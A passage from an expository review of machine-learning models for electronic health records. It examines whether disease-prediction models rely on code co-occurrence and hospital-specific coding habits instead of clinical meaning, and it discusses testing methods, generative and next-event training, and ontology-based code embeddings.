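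The names may hardly matter, or GPT-4o may have learned what the raw codes stand for, since a code such as I50.9 appears as ordinary text in many documents. In the second case, the researchers changed how they wrote the meaning but did not remove it. In the tEHR study, by contrast, each code became a new symbol that Mistral could not have learned anything about in pretraining.

Tests of earlier models suggest that GPT-4o could identify what many codes mean, at least roughly. *MedConceptsQA* (Ben Shoham and Rappoport, 2024) tested whether language models could choose the right description of a code from four options, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, was right on 95% of ICD-9 diagnosis codes when the wrong options came from anywhere in the coding system, but on only 47% when they were close neighbours of the right one. Several language models trained on medical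 text did no better than guessing. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) used the ICD-10 questions from *MedConceptsQA* to test newer models. On the easy questions, models with more than 40 billion parameters averaged 94.5%, and those with fewer than 7 billion averaged 41.4%.

Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, had models write out the names of codes. GPT-4 did best, and most of the better models' errors were on rare codes. GPT-4 was partly right about T36.5X1A, which it described as accidental poisoning by antimalarial drugs. The code stands for accidental poisoning by aminoglycosides, a group of antibiotics, but a model that predicts overdoses might need only the word "poisoning". Mistral 7B did badly on both common and rare codes, so a test with raw codes would probably have lowered its performance more than it lowered GPT-4o's.

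The overdose comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether meaning matters. Al Nahian and colleagues also describe switching to codes for diagnoses and procedures only, so the names of prescribed opioids may have stayed readable in both versions. Repeating the test with meaningless identifiers would be more informative, especially without fine-tuning, which would let the model learn which identifiers occur together.

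### Editing one entry in a record

Researchers can also change one entry in a patient's history without altering the model. The size of the response matters as well as whether the answer changes, because a test that counts only changed answers can miss large effects. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes a patient with a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Removing the family history lowered one model's preference score for the diagnosis by 9.50, but the diagnosis stayed at the top of its list. Another model's score fell by only 6.13, but its top diagnosis changed.

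One test is to change a detail that should change the diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) pairs cases that have identical symptoms but different past illnesses, such as a collapsed lung in one and a deep vein blood clot in the other, so the correct diagnoses differ. A model that gives the same answer to both has probably matched the symptoms to a familiar pattern and ignored the history.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) automated the search for influential codes in coded records (*Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning over Hypergraphs for Interpretable Clinical Predictions on EHR*). They trained a second network to find a small set of codes within a visit that is sufficient and necessary, meaning that the prediction should stay the same with only those codes and reverse without them. A clinical expert found these sets more reasonable than sets based on attention, but a set can look reasonable and still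 reflect co-occurrence. Xu and colleagues defend one example by pointing out that kidney disease, diabetes and heart disease are highly correlated, but a model that relied on co-occurrence would exploit that same correlation. They also used the search to help train the prediction model, so their results don't show how well the search would work as a check on an existing model.

Correlated codes make small changes in a model's predictions hard to interpret. If someone deletes E11.9 (type 2 diabetes) from the record of the invented patient in the first section, the record still contains metformin and a haemoglobin A1c test. Her predicted risk of heart failure might barely move, either because the model represents metformin as a diabetes drug or because metformin and E11.9 have always predicted the same things. On scoring, Redekop and colleagues make the related point that when a model misses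 the expected code, a correlated one is often among its top predictions.

Replacing a code with one that has the same meaning but different co-occurrence patterns would better distinguish whether a model uses meaning or co-occurrence. For example, a researcher could replace an ICD-10 code for heart failure with its ICD-9 equivalent. A model that uses the meaning should give nearly the same prediction. If the prediction changes substantially, it may be because the old code also reveals that the visit predates the switch to ICD-10.

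The reverse approach is to choose the edits by co-occurrence. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis into hospital notes and asked language models to summarize them. Some of the inserted diagnoses often accompany the patient's main diagnosis in coded records, and others rarely do. The main model repeated 24.6% of the common companions and 16.1% of the rare ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clinician reviewed 24 of the insertions and judged that only 14 were unsupported by the notes, which shows that a missing code is unreliable evidence that a patient doesn't have a condition. Because the task was summarization, even a clear difference would have been only indirect evidence about models that predict disease from codes.

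Tests should also measure the effect of an edit separately from accuracy. Sakib and colleagues tried to reduce false reports of drug use by giving Llama-70B three worked examples. The error rate fell from 66.2% to 48.3% in notes that recorded alcohol use, and from 28.8% to 11.7% in notes that did not. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, from 37.4 to 36.6 percentage points. The examples made the model more accurate but apparently did not reduce its tendency to infer drug use from the alcohol notes.

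### Matching patients on the suspected shortcut

If a model relies on a particular code, researchers can compare patients who all have it. Al Nahian and colleagues did something similar by choosing half of their control patients from people with no recorded overdose who had received opioids or stimulants or had a diagnosed problem with them. With descriptions and no fine-tuning, GPT-4o correctly identified 74% of these patients and 89% of the other controls as controls. MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, identified only 11% and 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on patients chosen in the same way raised its figures to 88% and 90%, so it treated exposure to the drugs as a weaker sign of overdose than before. The overdose patients were not matched on exposure, so exposure could still help the model tell the groups apart.

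Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, developed a stricter test for medical images. Removing information about age from a model's embeddings usually worsens its predictions of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The model may have used age as a shortcut because the patients with glaucoma were older. A second possibility, which Sharma calls overlap, is that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways, so removing age also removes signs of the disease.

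The test starts by removing age from each embedding x. The direction of age, d, is the average embedding of patients aged 60 or over minus the average for younger patients, scaled to length 1. Subtracting each embedding's component along that direction gives

x′ = x − (x · d) d.

Sharma does the same for sex, retrains a simple classifier on the new embeddings, and records the change in AUROC. Sharma then pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of age, so that age and sex no longer predict the disease. If the model used them as a shortcut, removing them should no longer lower the AUROC, whereas an overlap should still lower it. Because removing any direction can reduce accuracy, Sharma subtracts the average loss across 20 runs in which age and sex are randomly reassigned between patients, and repeats the whole procedure with 20 different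 pairings.

Removing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease, by up to 0.09. After matching, no loss was larger than 0.005, the smallest that the test can reliably detect. Sharma also checked the method on cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy patients widened the age gap between the groups. This nearly doubled one model's loss before matching but left its loss after matching almost unchanged. When Sharma shifted diseased patients' embeddings in the direction of age, the test detected the overlap but underestimated it, because the classifier recovered much of the missing signal from other features.

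The hypothetical hospital from the section on training, where code S comes from a software bundle and code C is a clinically central finding, shows how this would work for diagnoses. Of the 2,000 patients with the disease, 1,800 have S, as do 800 of the 8,000 without it. Matching patients with the disease to patients without it on S gives 800 pairs in which both have the code and 200 in which neither does. S now appears in 80% of each group, so it no longer helps predict the disease, while C still appears in 70% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others.

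| | AUROC with S and C | AUROC without S | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 patients | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| The 1,000 matched pairs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The loss disappears, so the model's use of S depended on the association between S and the disease in this hospital.

A researcher could test a real pair, such as diabetes and later heart failure, using patient embeddings from a model such as CLMBR-T-base. Subtracting the average embedding of patients without a diabetes code from the average of those with one would give a diabetes direction. The remaining steps would follow Sharma's, with each future heart failure patient paired with someone who has the same diabetes status and a similar age, sex and number of visits. If the loss remained after this matching, it would mean that the diabetes direction also contains other information about heart failure, perhaps about weight or kidney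 function.

If the loss disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret than it is for age. Diabetes can damage the heart, so its association with heart failure should hold in most hospitals, but matching would remove this association just as it removes the effect of S. Sharma's test detects whether the model relies on an association in the sample. Under Bellamy and colleagues' definition, whether that association is a shortcut depends on whether it changes between settings. Determining this requires data from a second setting or knowledge of the causes.

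Choosing the matching variables is also difficult. In four of Sharma's 12 combinations, a small loss remained after matching on age and disappeared only after matching on sex as well. Diabetes affects many more parts of a record, including metformin, blood sugar tests and several related codes, and matching on all of them would leave few pairs. One eye dataset gave only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex. EHRSHOT's positive labels for coeliac disease come from 13 patients, who would give even fewer pairs. Missing codes would also put some people with diabetes in the wrong pairs.

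Tools that examine a dataset before training could help researchers choose which variables to match on. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes one such tool, G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In a set of health record texts, G-AUDIT identified clinical specialty as the most likely source of bias, ahead of the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

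### Comparing embeddings with an ontology

Probing checks whether a model's embeddings reflect known medical relations. *SMI* (2026) clustered the embeddings of ICD codes and compared the clusters with the major ICD categories, using a score that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Its own embeddings scored 0.77, and those from BioBERT scored 0.39. But SMI builds its embeddings using a medical hierarchy, so the result mainly confirms that they retain that hierarchy. *METHOD* (2025) is more relevant to models that learn from records alone. It plots the code embeddings of two such models in two dimensions and concludes that its own model preserves the disease hierarchy better than ETHOS does. This conclusion rests on visual inspection of the plots, and reducing embeddings to two dimensions discards much of their information.

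Even a high score could come from co-occurrence alone, since the embeddings that Gronsbell and colleagues built purely from co-occurrence counts also did well on pairs with similar meanings.

A model does not necessarily use the information its embeddings contain. Sharma found that in one of the eye datasets, the model whose embeddings held the least information about age lost the most accuracy when age and sex were removed. How much a classifier relied on age depended on how age was related to the disease in its training data.

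### Testing at another hospital

Testing a model at a second hospital gives the most direct evidence that its patterns fail to carry over, but a fall in accuracy doesn't reveal why. The patients may be different, the outcome may be harder to predict, or the new records may lack codes the model relies on. When Gupta and colleagues applied CLMBR-T-base to MIMIC-IV, they could translate only 79.4% of the recorded events into its vocabulary and left out the rest. With its embeddings fixed, the model scored 0.793 for predicting death in intensive care. Fine-tuning on MIMIC-IV raised this to 0.861, close to the score of the small Transformer trained on that dataset from scratch. Fine-tuning may also teach the model the new hospital's habits, so the higher score is weaker evidence of what carried over from Stanford.

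Good results at a second hospital can also be misleading. If both hospitals in the two-hospital example had used the same software, the model would have passed the test while relying just as heavily on S.

Models that use names avoid the translation problem. Gupta and colleagues also tried tEHR on British general practice records with more than 241,000 different codes, which they found no way to translate into CLMBR-T-base's vocabulary. tEHR predicted pancreatic cancer within 12 months better than the other models they could run, but this again tested accuracy within one dataset. They left testing whether a tEHR model trained on one dataset predicts well on another to future work.

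## Does training a model to generate records reduce the reliance?

Li and colleagues showed that training models to generate their inputs reduced reliance on shortcuts in images and online comments, but they did not test medical codes. Researchers who work with health records mostly use a different kind of generative training, next-event pretraining, which directly rewards a model for learning which codes follow which. Most studies of it measure only accuracy.

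### Two meanings of "generative"

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given an input x. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), which describes how inputs look within each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) × p(y′), summed over every class y′.

To predict heart failure, a model trained to generate records would learn what records look like among patients who later develop the disease, and separately among those who don't. For a new patient, it would calculate how probable her record is in each group, then take into account how common heart failure is.

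A next-event model learns p(next event | history). It is generative in the sense that it can produce a record one event at a time, but it does not learn a separate distribution of records for each outcome. To predict a disease, researchers either train a small classifier on the model's embeddings or use the model to simulate many possible futures for a patient and count how many contain the disease.

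### How modelling the whole input can help

Gradient starvation may keep an ordinary classifier from learning much beyond a shortcut that fits most of its training examples. A generative classifier still has to model the rest of the input. In the two-hospital example, its loss depends on how well it predicts both C, the clinically central finding, and S, the code from the software bundle. It therefore has to learn how often C appears in each group of patients, no matter how well S separates the groups.

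Li and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients during training on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. In the ordinary classifier, the gradients from the majority of comments, where the shortcut works, soon vanished. The gradients from the exceptions started high but also shrank. In the generative classifier, the gradients stayed similar in both groups and grew slightly.

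They then compared the two approaches on five datasets, training every model from scratch and without any information about the shortcut. For text, the generative classifier was a language model trained on comments with a class marker in front of each one. It classified a new comment by calculating the comment's probability after each marker and choosing the class whose marker made the comment more probable. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and chose the class for which the model removed the noise best.

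The table shows accuracy in per cent. For Camelyon, "harder data" means images from a new hospital. For FMoW, it means images from a later period in the region with the lowest accuracy. For the other three datasets, it means the group of examples with the lowest accuracy, usually one in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary classifier, familiar data | Generative classifier, familiar data | Ordinary classifier, harder data | Generative classifier, harder data |
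|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | Tumour in a tissue image | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |

The generative classifier did better on the harder data every time. The Waterbirds result is fairly direct evidence of lower reliance, because the worst group consists of birds in front of the wrong background. Camelyon is closest to the medical problem, since its training images came from three hospitals and its test images from a fourth, and slide staining varied. But it measures accuracy at a new hospital rather than reliance on any particular feature, and Li and colleagues describe its results as noisy.

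On CivilComments, the gap between ordinary and worst-group accuracy fell from 37.3 to 18.4 points, but more than half of the drop came from lower accuracy on ordinary comments. Training on equal numbers from each class, a simpler remedy, reached 58.1% worst-group accuracy and 90.1% ordinary accuracy on the same dataset. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier's. The generative image models had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary ones, but size probably doesn't explain the difference, since larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds.

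### When the advantage disappears

To find out when generative classifiers help, Li and colleagues built an artificial dataset with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One stable feature has values close to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. A shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and another 1,024 features contain only noise. They compared linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with ordinary logistic regression.

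Linear discriminant analysis, a generative method, and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but linear discriminant analysis did much better on the examples where the shortcut was wrong. It gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression gave it considerable weight until it had thousands. The generative method seems to give the most weight to whichever feature varies least within a class.

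When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the stable feature to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis lost its advantage and did consistently worse than logistic regression, both overall and where the shortcut was wrong. The stable feature alone would still classify about 95% of examples correctly, which is better than the shortcut. Logistic regression also did better on both measures when the noise columns varied little, because it had less noise to overfit.

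This matters for medical codes because the clinically central information in a record is often unreliable. Guo and colleagues found that diagnosis codes are often missing even when a laboratory result shows the condition. In the two-hospital example, C is missing for 30% of patients with the disease, while S is missing for only 10%. A model that relies most on the most consistent feature would therefore favour S, the shortcut. The artificial dataset can't predict what would happen in real records, because codes are not measurements that follow a bell curve, but it gives little reason to expect the same benefit.

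### Why unlimited data would give the same answer

Bayes' rule places a more general limit on what generative training can change. If a generative classifier learns p(x | y) and p(y) exactly as they are at the training hospital, Bayes' rule gives the true p(y | x) for that hospital. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy reaches its lowest possible loss at the same p(y | x). With exact fits and unlimited data, both classifiers therefore make identical predictions for every record that can occur there.

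The patient with S but not C shows this in numbers. S and C are independent within each group, so the probability of her record is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 among patients with the disease and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 among the others. With a disease rate of 20%, Bayes' rule gives

(0.27 × 0.2) / (0.27 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8) = 0.054 / 0.126 = 43%.

This is the same 43% that the ordinary classifier learned, and it is just as wrong at the second hospital. The generative classifier has learned everything about C but still relies on S because S is informative at the first hospital.

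Any advantage of a generative classifier must therefore come from limited data, from models that cannot fit the data exactly, or from the way training proceeds. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The bird in a Waterbirds image nearly determines the label, so even an ordinary classifier with unlimited data would hardly need the background, and the generative one learns to rely on the bird from fewer examples. In disease forecasting, no code determines the outcome, so S would still influence the prediction. A generative classifier might still help with rare codes, for which data are always limited, but that would need testing on real records.

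### What next-event training rewards

One of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that next-event pretraining may not reduce the reliance. They moved the class marker from the start of each comment to the end, so the model learned to predict the words without knowing the class, and to predict the class from the words.

| Training on CivilComments | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
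| Predict only the class | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the words, then the class | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the words given the class | 79.8% | 61.4% |

All three versions used the same network. Learning to generate the text made almost no difference unless the model learned to do so separately for each class.

In a patient's record, the code that researchers want to predict also comes at the end. A next-event model estimates the probability of a heart failure code from the codes before it, just as an ordinary classifier would. The comparison with Li and colleagues' experiment is loose, because they trained the model on both objectives together, using one dataset, while next-event pretraining usually uses data from far more patients than the later task. Researchers could turn a record model into a generative classifier by putting the outcome first, so that every later prediction depends on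 it, but the health-record models described below don't do this.

Next-event training also rewards a model for learning habits specific to one hospital, because to model the whole record it must predict when the first hospital's software will add S.

### What large next-event models reproduce

The health-software company Epic Systems has trained some of the largest next-event models, which it calls Comet. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions with 62 million to 1 billion parameters. Epic trained them on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients.

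Waxler and colleagues tested directly whether Comet reproduces co-occurrence. They used the model to simulate 25 possible years for each of 20,000 patients and compared the simulated records with what happened to the same patients. The frequencies of individual diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures agreed closely with the real ones, as did the rates at which pairs of events occurred within the year. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence that the simulations are realistic. It also shows that the model learned to match the co-occurrence in the records, which is what its training loss rewards. The test cannot show whether the model represents why two events occur together, and it did not measure how much any prediction depended on a particular pair.

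Larger models matched the data better. Waxler and colleagues trained many smaller versions and found that, for a given amount of computation, the best number of parameters grows with computation to the power of 0.520 and the best amount of data to the power of 0.512. With ten times the computation, the model and the dataset should therefore each be about 3.3 times as large. As the training loss fell, scores on the medical tasks they checked improved too. But a lower loss means a closer match to everything in the records, including coding habits. Under Marty and colleagues' compression theory, a model should also start to learn the habits of individual hospitals when the dataset is large.

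Comet predicts well without further training on each task. For readmission within 30 days, the largest version had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model trained for that task. For new diagnoses of six diseases, Comet had a higher AUPRC than the specialised models on all six, but a higher AUROC on only one. Among patients treated for high blood fats, it scored lower than the specialised models on every diagnosis task, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why.

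Some of their tests hint at what the model uses. When Comet predicted the events of a single visit, it did better than a method that copied events from the patient's past, so it was not relying only on the repeated codes that inflate some scores. In another test, they gave it the records of patients who would later receive one of nine diagnoses of joint or autoimmune disease. Whatever the eventual diagnosis, Comet gave most of these patients at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis at some point. Waxler and colleagues suggest this is because osteoarthritis is common in people with joint pain and early diagnoses are often imprecise. If so, the model had partly learned what doctors tend to write down first. They also note that an early warning might only reflect tests that a doctor had already ordered because they suspected a disease. They did not test either explanation.

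Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025) found nearly the opposite about correlations in a much smaller study, *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*. They trained two small models on data from 8,916 patients with HIV and 3,910 with dangerously low blood pressure. The HIV data had five variables for each month, including the amount of virus in the blood and the drugs a patient took. The models learned from the first 40 months, with visits removed at random to imitate irregular appointments, and generated months 41 to 60. In both datasets, each generated variable had a realistic distribution on its own, but the models did not reliably reproduce the correlations between variables.

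Kuo and colleagues conclude that generative pretraining produces records that look realistic but are not clinically coherent. Their evidence supports this for small models trained on a few thousand patients with irregular data. Comet's results suggest that larger models can overcome at least part of the problem. Kuo and colleagues did not train a model with a different objective for comparison, so their experiment can't show that generative training caused the failure. Losing correlations also isn't the same as avoiding shortcuts, because the lost correlations can be useful ones, such as the link between a drug and the amount of virus. The study did not measure reliance on shortcuts, and neither of its datasets consisted of diagnosis codes.

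### Do next-event models hold up better at another hospital?

The most encouraging result on health records comes from intensive care. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 hospital stays from three American health systems. Experts had already translated the three sets of records into a common format. The models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later events, including death, mechanical ventilation and very low sodium.

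The next-event models turned each record into an embedding, and a logistic regression made the prediction from that embedding. Burkhart and colleagues compared them with boosted trees trained on event counts and a logistic regression trained on which events had occurred. The table shows the average AUROC and the fall they reported.

| Model | Same health system | Another health system | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
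| Next-event model, longer training | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| Next-event model, shorter training | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 |
| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

The boosted trees were slightly more accurate than the briefly trained next-event model in their own health system, but much less accurate elsewhere. This would be expected if the trees relied more on local habits. However, Burkhart and colleagues did not identify which events lost their predictive value, so the result shows only a difference in accuracy.

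The generative objective may not explain the difference. The next-event models were neural networks that read events in order, while both comparison models ignored order. Training a neural network of the same design directly on the 12 outcomes would have separated the effect of the objective from that of the design. It is also unclear how the transfer was done. The paper reports fitting the final logistic regression "on the training subset of each dataset", which could mean that it was fitted to patients at the receiving health system. That would have given the next-event models an adaptation step that the boosted trees lacked.

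The event types they list don't include diagnosis codes either. Most are drugs, vital signs and laboratory results, which probably vary less in meaning between hospitals than billing codes do. Training one model on all three systems together raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that future training objectives should target patients' health states, because the next-event loss also covers how hospitals deliver and document care.

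### Asking a question instead of simulating a future

Predictions from simulated futures have had mixed accuracy. Wornow and colleagues simulated 20 futures per patient, and none of their models beat CLMBR-T-base on any of three tasks, although the same kinds of model did much better with further training. In *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), however, simulations beat count models at predicting bypass surgery in patients with coronary disease and readmission for heart failure, and matched the best count model at predicting heart failure in people with diabetes.

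Part of the difficulty is that 20 simulated futures are too few to distinguish small risks. If a patient has a 1% risk of an event, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 will contain it. At a risk of 5%, the chance is still 36%. Many patients with very different risks therefore get the same estimate of zero.

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulation by training a model to answer questions. Each question is about whether a code, such as a diagnosis, will appear in the record within a given period, such as a year. It can also include conditions, such as the patient surviving until discharge. During training, the model receives a patient's history and a randomly chosen period, and estimates the probability that each code in the vocabulary will appear in that period. The loss is binary cross-entropy, averaged over all the codes. After training, the model can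 answer a new question in a single step.

Chandak and colleagues compared EveryQuery with a next-event model that simulated 20 futures per patient. They trained and tested both models separately on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Patients | Tasks | EveryQuery's average AUROC | Average lead | Tasks on which it was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 240,000 | 38 | 0.849 | 0.143 | 100% |
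| A large academic medical centre | 1.9 million | 100 | 0.836 | 0.127 | 94% |
| Northwestern intensive care | 24,000 | 27 | 0.866 | 0.016 | 67% |

EveryQuery's lead over the simulations was not statistically significant on the smallest dataset. On the two larger ones, its lead was greatest for rare events. For example, in predicting whether patients with heart failure would receive a code for moderately severe kidney disease within three years, EveryQuery scored 0.965 and the simulations scored 0.617. The simulations were better at predicting emergency visits in the general population, scoring 0.821 against EveryQuery's 0.728 for a visit within a year. EveryQuery also needed about 580 times less computation for each answer.

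These results are evidence about accuracy. EveryQuery's loss still rewards learning which codes appear after which others, but over a longer period than the next event. The diagnosis tasks require enough follow-up but do not appear to exclude patients who already have the code, so some of the highest scores for chronic diseases may come from repeated diagnoses. Chandak and colleagues also did not test the model at a new hospital, and the model can't be used on records with a different vocabulary.

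The lead may not even mean that EveryQuery learned better features. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, improved simulated predictions without changing the next-event model at all. At every step of a simulation, the model already calculates the probability that the next event will be the outcome. One of their methods keeps the outcome from occurring in the simulation and combines these probabilities as

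risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the probabilities at three steps are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, the risk from that future is 3.5%, whereas ordinary counting would give 0% or 100%. For dangerously high sodium in MIMIC-IV, this method came close to the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations while generating about 1/83 as many events. The gains were largest for rare outcomes, as they were for EveryQuery. Some of EveryQuery's lead could therefore come from removing random error, and a comparison with Solo and colleagues' method would show how much.

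Chandak and colleagues ran one test that bears on whether EveryQuery learned what codes mean. A broad code should be at least as probable as any narrower code below it, because a patient with type 2 diabetes necessarily has diabetes. EveryQuery's answers met this condition in 98.4% of comparisons on MIMIC-IV and 99.6% on the Northwestern data. But the test is easy to pass without knowing that one code is a kind of another. A broad code is always at least as common as each code below it, so a model that ignored the patient and gave every code its average frequency would score 100%.

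### Language models that write out diagnoses

*CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 generative language models, which answer by writing text, with three encoder classifiers, which turn a text into an embedding and score each possible diagnosis. The models read what doctors knew when a patient was admitted to the hospital that supplies MIMIC-IV, then predicted the diagnosis codes at discharge. Each model could name up to 20 diagnoses. The generative models wrote theirs in words, and a separate text model matched the words to codes.

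The best encoder listed the patient's main diagnosis for 80.9% of general hospital admissions. The best generative model did so for 54.1% when given only instructions and the note, and another, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, did so for 51.6%. Adding five similar patients with their diagnoses raised Qwen2's score to 53.0%, while adding five random patients lowered it to 41.6%. When Grundmann and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the five most helpful patients, its score was still only 62.6%.

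This is poor evidence against generative training, because the encoders had a large advantage. Grundmann and colleagues fine-tuned them on tens of thousands of notes from the same hospital, while the generative models saw at most five examples. The encoders could learn which diagnoses this hospital's coders usually record, which helped them on the test. The generative models found a larger share of the rare codes, perhaps because they depended less on how often a code appeared in the training data. But Grundmann and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not test either type of model at another hospital.

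The generative models also date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. A fairer comparison would fine-tune both types on the same records. Gupta and colleagues came closer to this with tEHR, whose fine-tuned language model beat models built for codes. However, their test patients came from the same hospital as the training data.

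## Does adding medical knowledge to codes reduce the reliance?

Medical knowledge can help a model by supplying the meaning of codes that were rare or absent in training, and by changing how much weight the model gives to common codes. The evidence that it helps with rare or unseen codes is fairly strong, but there is little evidence that it makes a model rely less on the co-occurrence of common ones, because most studies measured only accuracy.

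### Three ways to supply meaning

GRAM, a model from 2017, builds the embedding of each code from the code's ancestors in an ontology:

g = α₀e₀ + α₁e₁ + … + αₘeₘ

Here e₀ is the code's own vector, e₁ to eₘ are the vectors of its ancestors, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. The model learns the vectors and the weights. For example, the embedding for type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis would combine the code's own vector with those for type 1 diabetes and for diabetes in general. If the code is rare, the model can put most of the weight on the ancestors, whose vectors it also learns from patients with other diabetes codes.

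GRAM's vectors start out from GloVe, a method that fits vectors to co-occurrence counts, as Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues (2025), in *KEEP*, point out. Their own method, KEEP, works in the opposite order. It takes random walks through a graph of "is a" relations between diseases and trains vectors to predict which diseases turn up near each other on the walks. No patient data enters this step. KEEP then refines the vectors on patient records with the loss

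loss = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ)(wᵢ · vⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰|².

The first sum comes from GloVe. Xᵢⱼ is how often codes i and j occur in the same patient's history, wᵢ and vⱼ are their vectors, and f keeps very common pairs from dominating. The second sum penalises moving wᵢ away from the ontology vector wᵢ⁰, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If each code had a single number instead of a vector, and everything else stayed fixed, the best value would be a weighted average of the value that best fits the records and the ontology value. The weights would be F, the amount of evidence in the records, and λ. With λ = 1, the records would get 9% of the weight for a rare code with F = 0.1 and 99% for a common code with F = 100.

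Researchers can also use a language model to turn a code's description into an embedding, as Hegselmann and colleagues do for whole patient records. In *MedRep* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini first writes a short clinical explanation of each code. A smaller language model then converts the code's name and explanation into an embedding, and a further step moves the embeddings of codes linked in a medical vocabulary closer together.

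MERA, from *Memorize and Rank* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), stores the meaning of diagnosis codes in the language model itself. It trains the model to memorise each code's definition and to rank the diagnoses a patient might receive next. MERA predicted diagnoses more accurately than earlier models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, but this doesn't show whether it relied less on diagnosis co-occurrence.

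### More meaning without less co-occurrence

Elhussein and colleagues compared several sets of embeddings with an ontology and with disease co-occurrence in UK Biobank. For the ontology, they scored two diseases as similar if their closest shared ancestor was a narrow category. BioGPT is a language model trained on biomedical articles.

| Embedding | Source | Correlation with the ontology | Correlation with co-occurrence |
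|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | Ontology | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GloVe | Patient records | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| KEEP | Ontology, then patient records | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| BioGPT | Disease names | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| BioGPT with broader terms | Names of the disease and its ancestors | 0.67 | 0.36 |

KEEP preserved nearly all of the ontology's structure, but it also matched co-occurrence more closely than GloVe, which used only co-occurrence. Elhussein and colleagues intended this, because they want embeddings to reflect which diseases patients have together. A prediction model that uses KEEP therefore has at least as much information about co-occurrence as one that uses GloVe, and more about what the codes mean.

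The combination improved accuracy. Among people with type 2 diabetes, 1.7% had peripheral vascular disease, a narrowing of the arteries outside the heart and brain. KEEP predicted it with an AUPRC of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the ontology vectors and 0.13 for GloVe. The differences were smaller for most other outcomes. For kidney failure in people with chronic kidney disease, GloVe scored slightly higher than KEEP (0.36 against 0.35). All these tests used the dataset the models were trained on.

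### Descriptions and rare codes

The most informative experiment on code descriptions is EHRAdapt (September 2026), by Goncalves and colleagues. EHRAdapt connects medical events to an existing language model whose own weights stay fixed. It represents each event by the vector

e = P(z) + r.

Here z is an embedding of the event's description from BioLORD, a biomedical language model trained on clinical ontologies. P is a learned projection, shared by all events, that converts z into an input for the main language model. Each event has its own correction r. All corrections are mixtures of the same 64 directions, so they need about 5 million parameters instead of 161 million.

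Because P is shared, training on common events can help with rare ones. If the model adjusts P to predict common heart failure codes better, the vector of a rare heart failure code with a similar description moves too. But the model has to learn the correction, which captures what is particular about an event, from that event's own appearances.

Goncalves and colleagues trained EHRAdapt to predict the next event in the records of about 4 million patients, using three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then removed or changed parts of EHRAdapt. The table shows the average loss on new patients for one of the smaller models, OLMo 2 1B. A loss 0.1 higher means the model typically gave about 10% less probability to the events that occurred.

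| Version | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Full model | 2.847 |
| Descriptions shuffled among events | 2.888 |
| No descriptions | 2.959 |
| Projection fixed, with corrections | 3.158 |
| No corrections | 3.217 |

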